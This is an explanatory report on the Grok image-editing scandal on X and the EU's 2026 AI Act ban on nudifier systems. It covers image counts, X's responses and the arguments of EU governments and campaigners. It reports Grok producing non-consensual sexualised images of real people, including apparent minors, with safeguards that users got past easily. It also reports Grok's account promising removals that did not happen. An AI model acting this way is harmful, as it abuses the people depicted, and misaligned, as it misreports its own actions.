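# The Grok deepfake scandal and the European Parliament's 2026 ban on AI nudifier apps

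## Grok's picture editor, the AI Act and how EU laws are amended

In late December 2025 the social network X added an "edit image" button to pictures in users' posts, and some users used the chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women and some of them children, into sexual images. On 11 March 2026 the political groups in the European Parliament agreed to add a ban on AI systems that make such images to a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban became law in July 2026 and has applied since 2 December 2026.

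### Grok and the "edit image" button

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI released in November 2023. The company has since merged and changed its name. Grok has its own website and apps and is built into X, where users can call on it in public conversations. It has made pictures since August 2024, at first with Black Forest Labs' Flux model and from December 2024 with xAI's own model, Aurora. Reporters who tried both versions found few limits, though both blocked nudity. xAI loosened that limit in July 2025, when it released Grok Imagine, a tool that makes pictures and six-second videos from written descriptions, with a "Spicy" mode for nudity and sexual content. xAI said the tool had safeguards against fake nudes of real people, but users got past them immediately.

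Grok began editing existing photographs in March 2025, when users could first upload a picture and describe the changes they wanted. The "edit image" function let them do this directly from posts on X. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), a user hovered over a picture, clicked an icon, typed a request and had the altered version within seconds. Musk advertised the function on 25 December with a video of somebody adding two children to a photograph of a couple. Users could edit other people's pictures as well as their own. X switched the function on for everyone, offered no way to opt out and did not notify people when a stranger altered their picture. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that a second button turned a photograph into a short video.

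The ability to edit other people's pictures with Grok was older than the first complaints suggested. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025), a post on a web developer's blog, says that X's mobile app had offered the same kind of edit since at least April 2025, eight months before the website's button, in a menu that appeared when the user pressed and held a picture. X had also let any user reply to a post, tag Grok and ask for an edit, according to Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now*. In December, the website began showing the option to anyone whose cursor passed over a picture, and Roboin expected more people to use it for that reason. Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, dates the flood of complaints about undressed women and children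 to the button's arrival.

Under X's terms of service, users license the company to modify what they post and to pass that right on to others. Roboin suggests that this may amount to indirect consent to editing. But the licence comes from the person who posted the picture, and the person shown in it may be someone else, who may not have an account.

Grok also posted its edits publicly, as replies under the original post, where the person depicted and her followers could see them. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats this as the reason X itself came under scrutiny, because the social network was now publishing material its own chatbot had helped to make, whereas before it had only carried what users uploaded.

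Software for undressing people in photographs is older than Grok. Fake nudes of celebrities circulated on the internet in the 1990s, but making one took some skill with an image editor. In June 2019 an anonymous developer released DeepNude, a program for Windows and Linux that did the work automatically. It produced only female bodies, even from a photograph of a man, because the developer had found more nude pictures of women to train it on. The developer withdrew it within days, but copies were already circulating. In July 2019 a free bot appeared on the messaging app Telegram that turned a user's photograph into a nude version within minutes. A year later its main channel had more than 45,000 members, and people had shared an estimated 24,000 of its images. From 2023 these tools, which became known as nudifiers, were also available in the main app stores, though by late 2024 most were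 websites that charged a fee. Users had to find all of these tools themselves and post the results elsewhere if they wanted others to see them, whereas X offered the tool alongside the photograph and already had an audience.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. Like the EU's product-safety laws, it sets requirements for companies that want to offer an AI system in the EU, and these get stricter as the risk rises. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes four levels of risk in its summary of the Act.

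At the top are the practices that Article 5 prohibits outright. Before the Omnibus, as the 2026 package of amendments is known, there were eight:

- manipulating people in ways that harm them
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of, for instance, children or disabled people
- social scoring, meaning the rating of people by their behaviour or character with unjustified consequences for them
- predicting from a profile alone that somebody will commit a crime
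- collecting faces in bulk from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or in schools
- inferring such things as race, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data
- live biometric identification by the police in public places, with exceptions

The ban on nudifiers is the ninth prohibition in the AI Act. The first eight have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026, more than half a year after the Grok scandal.

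High-risk systems, the next category, are legal but closely regulated. They include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Their providers will have to assess risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make sure that a human can oversee the system.

The third level consists of transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as artificial. Certain deepfakes also need a visible label. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. Everything else, which is most AI in use, carries minimal or no risk and gets no new rules. Separate duties cover general-purpose models, the large models on which chatbots and many other systems run. Before the ban, image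 generators fell mainly under the third level. Transparency duties suit a faked news photograph reasonably well, since the harm lies in viewers believing it. They do much less for a woman whose classmates or colleagues are sharing a sexual picture of her that is correctly labelled as AI-generated.

Under the AI Act's definitions, which Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) reproduces, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the system or has its seat in the EU, so an American company like xAI is covered once it offers Grok there. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as an advertising agency that makes pictures with Grok.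 The definition excludes anyone who uses the system in a personal, non-professional activity, and the Act separately exempts such people from deployers' obligations. A man who has Grok undress a photograph of his neighbour for his own amusement is therefore neither a provider nor a deployer, and the Act puts no duty on him, though his country's criminal law may.

Article 5 itself follows this division. Most of its prohibitions cover "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system, according to the current text set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers place systems on the market and put them into service, while deployers use them.

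### The yearly review of the prohibited list

The legislators expected the list in Article 5 to become outdated, so Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether it needs amending. The Commission must send its findings to the European Parliament and to the Council, where member states' governments sit. The first of these assessments is the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). In it, the Commission adopts two conditions that must both be met to reopen the list. A new or emerging AI practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under the existing prohibitions, and other EU laws must leave a gap.

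Even when both conditions hold, the Commission cannot add a prohibition by itself, because Article 5 changes only through new legislation. It can, however, extend the list of high-risk uses through a delegated act, a secondary rule it adopts under powers the legislators have given it.

For the first review, the Commission consulted the member states in May 2025. Most of those present saw no need to change Article 5, as did nine that answered in writing, mainly because the prohibitions had applied for only a few months and there was little experience to judge by. A public consultation that summer drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% of the respondents proposed further prohibitions, and several raised AI systems that generate nude images. The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and the end of May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, an organisation of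 mostly wealthy countries. Based on this evidence, it flagged AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people as a potential gap in Article 5.

The consultations and the incidents all predate the "edit image" button, so the Commission was aware of nudifiers before Grok made them famous. But the report itself is dated 20 May 2026, after the scandal and two weeks after Parliament and Council had agreed on the ban. We therefore can't tell from it what the Commission would have concluded, or how soon, without the scandal.

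### How an EU law changes

Amending the AI Act follows the same procedure as passing it, which the EU treaties call the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission drafts a proposal and sends it to the directly elected Parliament and to the Council, which must both adopt the same text for it to become law. Each can also delete, rewrite or add provisions, so the final law can contain rules the Commission never proposed.

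The Council and Parliament first work out their own positions. In the Council, the governments agree on a common position, called the general approach, which serves as their negotiating mandate. In Parliament, one or more committees take charge of the proposal and appoint rapporteurs, members who draft the committee's report and seek a compromise among the political groups. The committees vote on the report, and then Parliament as a whole (the plenary) votes on the mandate.

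Two committees shared the Omnibus, one responsible for the internal market and consumer protection and the other for civil liberties, justice and home affairs. Their rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew. The political groups reached the 11 March agreement at this stage, before the committee vote. It settled what they wanted Parliament to ask for, and the member states had no part in it.

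Once Parliament and the Council each have a negotiating mandate, their negotiators meet with the Commission in talks called a trilogue and try to agree on a single text. If they succeed, Parliament and the Council must still formally approve it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the resolution that closed Parliament's side of the Omnibus, records how they avoid approving different texts. The Council promised by letter to accept Parliament's position, and Parliament then adopted the negotiated text in place of the amendments it had voted for in March. After the Council's decision, the law needed only signatures and publication in the EU's Official Journal. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication.

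### What the Commission proposed in November 2025

The Omnibus, the EU's term for a law that amends several others at once, began as an attempt to make the AI Act less burdensome. The Commission published it on 19 November 2025, about five weeks before the "edit image" button appeared, as part of a wider programme to cut companies' administrative burdens by at least 25% by the end of 2029 (European Commission, 2025). The Omnibus also responded to delays. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to comply with them were behind schedule, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them.

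Niestadt (2026) describes the main changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service. The largest was a delay to the high-risk rules, which would wait until standards or other compliance tools were ready, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as lifts or toys. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understood AI; the Commission and the member states would be responsible for encouraging this instead. Medium-sized firms would get some of the simplified paperwork already available to small ones. The Commission estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year, more than half from the change to staff training. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

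Two of the proposals were relevant to a product like Grok, though the Commission had drafted them before the scandal. One would give providers of generative AI already on the market six more months to start marking its output as artificial. The other would have the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms, as well as systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider.

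Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, compares the three institutions' positions, and a ban on nudifiers appears only in those of the Council and of Parliament's committees, both from March 2026. A new prohibition was a slightly odd fit for a law meant to lighten the rules. In the preamble to the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the legislators say that the ban protects women, children and others from serious harm, and that it makes clear to providers and deployers what their obligations are. The second reason ties the ban to the Omnibus's original purpose.

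## What Grok produced in the winter of 2025–26 and how X responded

### From the first cases to the peak

In May 2025, two months after Grok gained the ability to edit uploaded photographs, cases began to surface of X users having it replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie. In August, a group of civil-society and child-safety organisations warned xAI in a letter that a flood of non-consensual deepfakes was one small step away. Three experts quoted in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) said xAI ignored such warnings.

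Requests to undress people multiplied during December, and an "edit image" button appeared around the 24th. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that Grok's account posted an apology on 28 December for having made sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16. On New Year's Eve, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the image tool surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

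Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, was among the first people affected. Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, she posted a photograph of herself in a red dress with her cat. The next day she saw strangers asking Grok to strip her to a bikini. She told Reuters she had assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested there, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones.

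### How many images

Reuters published the first count. Its reporters read the public requests to Grok during ten minutes around midday, US Eastern Time, on 2 January, and found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Most of the targets were young women. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, so a little over a quarter of the often-repeated 102 requests demonstrably worked. Ten minutes is too short to estimate a daily total. Reuters also found that most of the requests had vanished from X within 90 minutes, so researchers who collected posts later probably missed some.

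*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the original AI Forensics report, covers a slightly earlier period and uses a much larger sample of 20,000 images, which Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. Bouchaud did not filter the images by content. He used Google's Gemini model to classify what each one showed and checked 100 by hand. In 53% of the images, people wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The collection is not exhaustive, and it stops on 1 January, when the surge had just begun.

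Gemini also classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing somebody who looked 18 or younger. AI Forensics notes in its later brief that these young people were not necessarily in minimal attire, so the 2% is not the share of sexualised images of children. Bouchaud went through these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women, some very young, in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes.

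The best-known figure, 6,700, comes from Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes. She analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, and about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed somebody, according to *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. That rate amounts to about 161,000 images over the full day. Some articles wrongly credit AI Forensics with finding 6,700 images in total, but the number is an hourly rate and does not appear in Bouchaud's report.

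Oh found that the next five websites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour, which heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* takes to mean all five combined. She also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, a much higher share than anybody else found. If that share held on the day she counted, Grok was posting roughly 7,900 images an hour in total, whereas the New York Times' total averages about 20,000 an hour. She may have seen only part of the output, in which case her hourly figure is too low and her 85% may not be typical of the rest.

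One of the two estimates that cover the whole peak comes from Conger and colleagues. They took the total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models. One model picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether an image was sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. Conger and colleagues concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, most likely sexualised women, and they call this estimate conservative.

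The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over eleven days from 29 December. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. A table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to the total gives 3,002,712. An image counted if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. The Center is not a neutral party, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and in January 2026 his appeal was pending.

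Most of the gap between 41% and 65% could come from what each group counted, because the Center included men and children while the New York Times counted only women. If 53% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed people in minimal attire and 81% of those people were women, then about 43% of all images showed women in minimal attire. This is close to the 41% that the New York Times found with different models and different images. Oh's count works out to 161,000 sexualised images per day, the New York Times' to 200,000 and the Center's to about 273,000. These numbers come from separate methods and differ by less than a factor of two, so it seems safe to say that Grok posted well over a million sexualised images in under two weeks.

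The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample, which scales to 23,338. With so few cases, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition used matters more than sampling error. Applying Bouchaud's rate of 30 images in 20,000 to the same total would give only about 7,000, though that rate comes from a narrower test and a sample that mostly predates the surge. Both groups also had to judge age by appearance, so some of the people counted may have been young-looking adults.

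None of these counts measures consent. The news agency AFP points out, in an article carried by LexisNexis, that the Center's report does not give the number of images made without it. If a woman had Grok change her own beach photograph, the result would be among the three million. Such cases were probably a small minority. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of those replies the user calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. These figures cover every sort of request, including questions, and the author of a post is not always the person in the picture, but they are consistent with the complaints.

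### What the images showed

The EU's ban applies to realistic depictions of a person's intimate parts or of sexual activity. A picture of someone in a bikini may contain neither, so the total of three million does not show how much of the material the ban would cover.

Images of people in swimwear or underwear probably made up most of what Grok posted on X at the peak. The evidence is indirect, because neither the New York Times nor the Center separates swimwear from more explicit material. But "minimal attire" in Bouchaud's sample meant mainly underwear and bikinis, and the most common words in users' requests included "bikini" and "clothing". All 102 requests that Reuters counted were for bikinis.

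**Transparent clothing** can show what a bikini covers, so it falls between swimwear and nudity. Nobody counted it separately in January. Reuters found translucent or extremely small bikinis in images from the 21 requests that Grok fully carried out, and Bouchaud found transparent clothes in the 30 images of girls and young women.

The most detailed breakdown comes from after the peak. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected public conversations with Grok on X from 19 February to 27 March. They identified about 1,500 in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced one. One conversation could involve several kinds of edit:

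- 60.4% made the person's appearance more revealing
- 54.1% put them in a sexualised outfit
- 42.2% removed clothing or increased nudity
- 20.2% changed the pose or the camera angle
- 14.7% changed the material of the clothes or made them more transparent
- 5.2% replaced the clothes with swimwear

Swimwear is surprisingly rare in this list given how the scandal began, probably in part because X had by then announced a block on bikini edits. The 42.2% is not necessarily the share of nude pictures, because clothing can be removed only down to underwear.

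Most of the images and videos showing nudity or sexual acts came from Grok's separate website and app. AI Forensics describes Grok Imagine's output there as vastly more explicit than what Grok's account posted on X. In early January, the group and WIRED examined about 800 images and videos that the group had recovered. AI Forensics later analysed 2,000 user conversations, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it was deepfakes of politicians. heise online, citing WIRED, reported that Google had indexed this material, which users had not meant to publish. The collections prove that Grok made such images but not how often, because neither is a random sample. Explicit material also appeared on X. Bouchaud documents a thread under a teenager's photograph in which Grok carried out requests that went well beyond swimwear.

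**Apparent minors** appear in all of these groups. Those in the images that Bouchaud and the Center found on X were mostly shown in revealing clothing, by the definitions they used. The website material was worse. In almost 10% of the 800 items, AI Forensics found sexual content showing people who looked very young, some of it photorealistic. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, also reported sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 made with Grok's app, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

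Most of the people in the pictures were not famous, at least at first. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6% of all images. Among the sexualised images from February and March, Fontana and colleagues classed 25.1% of the targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals. The rest included adult performers, politicians and other public figures. About four in five targets presented as women.

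### X's first response

On 2 January Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised to fix them. The chatbot itself writes the account's posts, and they are a poor guide to what the company was doing. The Star reported that when victims complained to Grok directly, it often apologised and promised to remove the pictures, but in many cases the pictures stayed up and new ones followed. xAI itself replied to journalists with "Legacy Media Lies". The promised fix had no visible effect at first. heise online's *X fails to intervene* describes a bikini image that a user obtained on 3 January, and Oh made her count on 5 January.

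Musk answered some of the bikini pictures with laughing emojis, but on 3 January he warned that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it. Three days later, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history and did not mention the images.

Victims could still report pictures to X, but this often achieved little. A 23-year-old student whom Bloomberg calls Maddie found on New Year's Day that two strangers had used Grok to undress her in a photograph taken at a bar. She and her friends reported the pictures and received no answer. When she reported another post by one of the same users, X replied that it broke no rules. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit, from before Grok could edit pictures, in which reports of non-consensual sexual images on X led to no removals in three weeks,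 while copyright complaints worked quickly.

### The limit to paying users

The first restriction came on 9 January (8 January in some American accounts), when Grok's account announced that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The number of images fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues.

The limit applied only to pictures that Grok's account posted in replies, so people who did not pay could still use the "edit image" button and Grok's website and app. It also did not change what Grok would do for subscribers, who could go on undressing strangers (Futurism, 2026). AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of image generations before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. The group complained that X was charging for the capability instead of removing it. Still, a paywall does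 reduce casual abuse, and it links each request to somebody's payment details.

### Musk's denial and the restriction of 14 January

On 14 January Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" made by Grok and put their number at "literally zero". He referred only to naked images. Most of the evidence from X concerned children in swimwear or transparent clothing, and the Center's definition of a sexualised image did not require nudity, so those findings do not directly contradict him. His denial is much harder to reconcile with the material from Grok's website that WIRED and AI Forensics had reported on a week earlier, which included what looked like minors in sexual content. Nobody can prove what Musk knew, but if he meant to tell the public that Grok had made no such images, he was very probably wrong.

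Later that day X announced that it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, DW). Unlike the earlier limit, this one also applied to paying users. X promised further blocks in places where such images were illegal, but did not name those places.

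Such images did become less common on X itself. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Those dates are no later than the day of the announcement, so some of the drop must have come from the paywall or from changes X had not yet made public. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into other tight or scanty clothing.

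Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

The restriction had much less effect outside Grok's public account. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and each other fully dressed and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests.

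That is a fall from 82% to 67%, which could easily be chance with so few requests. The test shows that Grok would still sexualise people against their will. It does not show whether Grok would produce the most explicit material, because the reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, and they did not get any. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, which suggests that xAI could have blocked them too.

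A reporter for The Verge got similar results with photographs of himself. Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. AI Forensics was still finding suspected minors in Grok Imagine's output on 19 January, according to its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) update.

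### February to November 2026

Grok continued to make sexualised pictures of real people on X despite the restriction. The best evidence is again the study by Fontana and colleagues, which began five weeks after the announcement. They sampled Grok's public replies at random times each day and collected about two million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok. A multimodal AI model could retrieve and assess 50,041 of these. It flagged 2,643 as sexualised pictures of real people, made on request. After human annotation, about 1,500 remained, or roughly 3% of those assessed. Such pictures appeared throughout the five weeks of sampling.

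Three per cent is far below the shares from early January, but the figures are not directly comparable. Bouchaud and the Center counted any picture of a person in swimwear, including pictures that nobody objected to. Fontana and colleagues counted a picture only if the user had explicitly asked for a real person to be sexualised and Grok had complied. Their study also gives no new total, because the researchers do not know how many images Grok posted. It does show that X's block let some of these images through even on the public account, the one place where X had promised that it would work.

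By 19 March xAI also required a subscription to use Grok Imagine on the website and in the app, ending the free access that the January paywall had left. Like that paywall, the change restricted who could use the tool more than what it would make.

Two assessments from June suggest partial improvement. WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women among users' public creations on Grok's website, though filters had by then reduced undressing, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the links WIRED had found. In the same month, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded after an investigation that xAI had launched the image tool without proper safeguards (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). Dufresne said sexualised deepfakes were less common on X but still available. He had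 recommended suspending the tool until the safeguards were in place, but the companies declined, according to FIPA (2026), a Canadian privacy association.

X had changed its account by November, when Oregon and Virginia sued over the images. In a statement quoted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026), the company conceded that some people had found ways to misuse Grok Imagine earlier in the year. It said that they had worked hard to get around the safeguards, and that it had promptly tightened them. The statement was about sexual content involving minors, so it is difficult to reconcile with Musk's "literally zero".

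AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough on X in the first days of January. The claim about safeguards therefore does not describe what happened there, though it may be true of some of the most explicit material from Grok Imagine. The new statement also describes protections only against "explicit images of minors or real people", and many of the pictures that started the scandal, such as those of women in bikinis, would not necessarily count as explicit.

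## Who wanted the ban, who objected, and why

In the dispute over the EU's ban, people argued mostly about who should prevent AI images that undress people without their consent, and about whether the Omnibus was the right law to use. Almost nobody defended the images. X and xAI told the Amsterdam District Court in March 2026 that they, too, wanted to stop Grok from making them (*Interim judgment of 26 March 2026*, 2026).

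### Governments and MEPs in favour

Spain made the firmest demand. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) reproduces the written comments that 21 member states sent in February 2026 on a draft of the Omnibus by Cyprus, which then chaired the Council. Spain had asked for a new prohibition in Article 5 in an earlier round, but Cyprus had not included one. Spain replied that its proposal remained in place and added the words "Red line". It cited the mass spread of non-consensual intimate content made by Grok, which it dated to December 2024, evidently a slip for 2025.

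One government can't block the Omnibus alone, because the Council decides by qualified majority. But by 10 March, France, Germany and Slovakia had joined Spain in threatening to block it, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position*.

The Spanish government was also changing its criminal law. La Moncloa's press release *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) mentions a bill then before the Spanish parliament that would make sexual deepfakes an offence. Spain seems to have seen the two measures as complementary, with the criminal code covering the person who makes an image and the AI Act covering the company that offers the tool.

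France, whose comments start from child sexual abuse material, argued that criminal law would not be enough by itself. It read the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms must handle illegal content and wider risks, as prohibiting the spread of such material on the major platforms. But in its view, neither the DSA nor the AI Act expressly prohibited generating it. Criminal law punishes people who make the material, but mostly afterwards, and it can't keep a system designed for the purpose off the market. France therefore wanted a rule that binds companies before anybody has used their products to do harm.

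France wrote this reasoning almost entirely about children, but its draft also covered sexual images of adults, and the point about timing applies to both. Copies of DeepNude remained after the program was withdrawn, and a later prosecution could not have taken back the pictures that X users had made of Julie Yukari.

Still, France overstates a little what Article 5 can do. The AI Act does not require a company to get permission before it releases an image generator, so the authorities will often learn of a prohibited system only once people are using it, much as the police learn of a crime after it happens. The more important difference from criminal prosecution is that a rule for providers gives one company a reason to change its product, while prosecutors would have to find thousands of users one at a time, some of them anonymous or abroad.

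Ireland, where X's European company is based, also supported using the Omnibus for the ban. It wanted to prohibit systems that let people generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate content, and asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

Governments that wanted the ban did not all want more regulation in general. France and Spain both supported it but disagreed about much of the rest of the Omnibus. In the same set of comments, France asked the Council to drop a duty on companies to document why they consider certain systems not to be high-risk, which it considered needless paperwork. Spain resisted moving the AI rules for products such as toys and lifts into those products' own laws, because it saw this as deregulation.

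Some campaigners made a similar case to France's. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch "strongly" supported the new prohibition in its April 2026 position paper, *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, because existing rules such as the DSA mainly deal with how platforms spread this material.

A coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament pushed for the ban, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate it, told Politico that the effort was "not only about Grok" but about "how much power we are willing to give AI to degrade people", as Duball and White report in *MEPs reach preliminary political agreement on AI omnibus*. In Greens/EFA's *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU* (2026), Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the group in the internal market committee,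 called the ban a huge win for women's rights and child protection. In a later press release, *AI trilogue deal to ban AI nudifier tools*, the group argued that nudifiers have no legitimate use.

In the June plenary debate, Michael McNamara, one of the two rapporteurs, described systems that humiliate real people, overwhelmingly women and children, and that "industrialize that for profit", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. X's January paywall gave some support to his point about profit.

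These arguments are strongest against software made for undressing people. An app that only turns photographs into nudes has hardly any lawful customers. Grok also answers questions and edits holiday pictures, so it can't be banned on the grounds that it has no legitimate use. A ban that covers Grok needs a different justification, which is that a company offering a general tool must guard against abuse it can foresee. Parliament's negotiators seem to have accepted this. Duball and White report that the version the negotiators agreed on 11 March would not apply to companies with effective safety measures.

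### Governments with doubts about the Omnibus

Finland objected to the timing. The Omnibus could postpone the high-risk rules only if it became law before they took effect on 2 August 2026. Finland wrote that new prohibited practices would complicate the negotiations and push the package "ever closer to the start of August 2026", and that it did not support this. Companies and public bodies needed to know their obligations well in advance.

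This worry was reasonable and proved partly right, since the EU published the law on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. But the ban probably did not cause most of the delay. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, describes a dispute over industrial machinery as the central battle of the final negotiations. Spain's government reports a strong debate on the rules for machinery and other products, but no comparable fight over nudifiers. Companies had also known the main points since negotiators announced their deal on 7 May, though Finland had asked for more notice than that.

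Belgium's position was closer to Spain's. It supported a new prohibition and agreed that people needed protection in advance, but did not want the ban to delay the Omnibus. It also said it would pay close attention to the Council lawyers' conclusions on adding the ban. Belgium did not spell out its legal concern, but an obvious question was whether a new prohibition belonged in a proposal that the Commission had presented as technical simplification.

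Slovenia also backed Spain's efforts, but warned against duplicating existing EU laws on the issue. Overlapping laws can leave a company facing two authorities and two sets of penalties for the same conduct.

In the preamble to the final law, the European Union's legislators accept that conduct covered by the ban may also violate criminal law. They state that the ban does not prevent a prosecution or take away victims' remedies under national law. Where penalties under the AI Act amount to criminal ones, member states must make sure that nobody is punished twice for the same conduct. The Omnibus was meant to simplify the law, and these provisions do not do that.

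Industry's complaints in March were mostly about matters other than the ban. Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told Duball and White that he saw "worrying signals" in Parliament's agreement, namely a shorter grace period for marking AI-generated content and the return of a registration duty. A letter from 48 European trade associations asked for more delays and for exemptions where other laws already covered a product. None of the objections in Duball and White's article are to the ban itself, though Greens/EFA says that lobbying endangered it. Few companies would have wanted to defend nudifiers in public, so the lack of public objections is weak evidence that none objected in private.

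### EDRi's case against the way the EU did it

EDRi published its critique in June 2026, after negotiators had reached their deal and before Parliament's final vote. Eight other organisations joined it, including Amnesty International, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. They called the harm "real and severe" and described making non-consensual intimate images as gender-based abuse, but they urged MEPs to vote against the entire Omnibus, including the ban.

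EDRi objects partly on procedural grounds. It argues that a new prohibition should have gone through the Commission's yearly review under Article 112, which would have let the Commission compare ways of dealing with the harm and consult the people most affected. Instead, legislators rushed the ban into a law that was supposed to make technical adjustments. EDRi is more worried that this sets a precedent, and that a different majority could use another simplification package to remove safeguards it dislikes.

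The legislators explain why they wanted the ban in recitals 10 and 11 of the law's preamble. In recital 10, they acknowledge that Article 5 is subject to review under Article 112, and state that the widespread use of AI systems that make non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material has made an amendment necessary. In recital 11, they add that these systems "enable abuse at scale" and have created an urgent need for an explicit prohibition.

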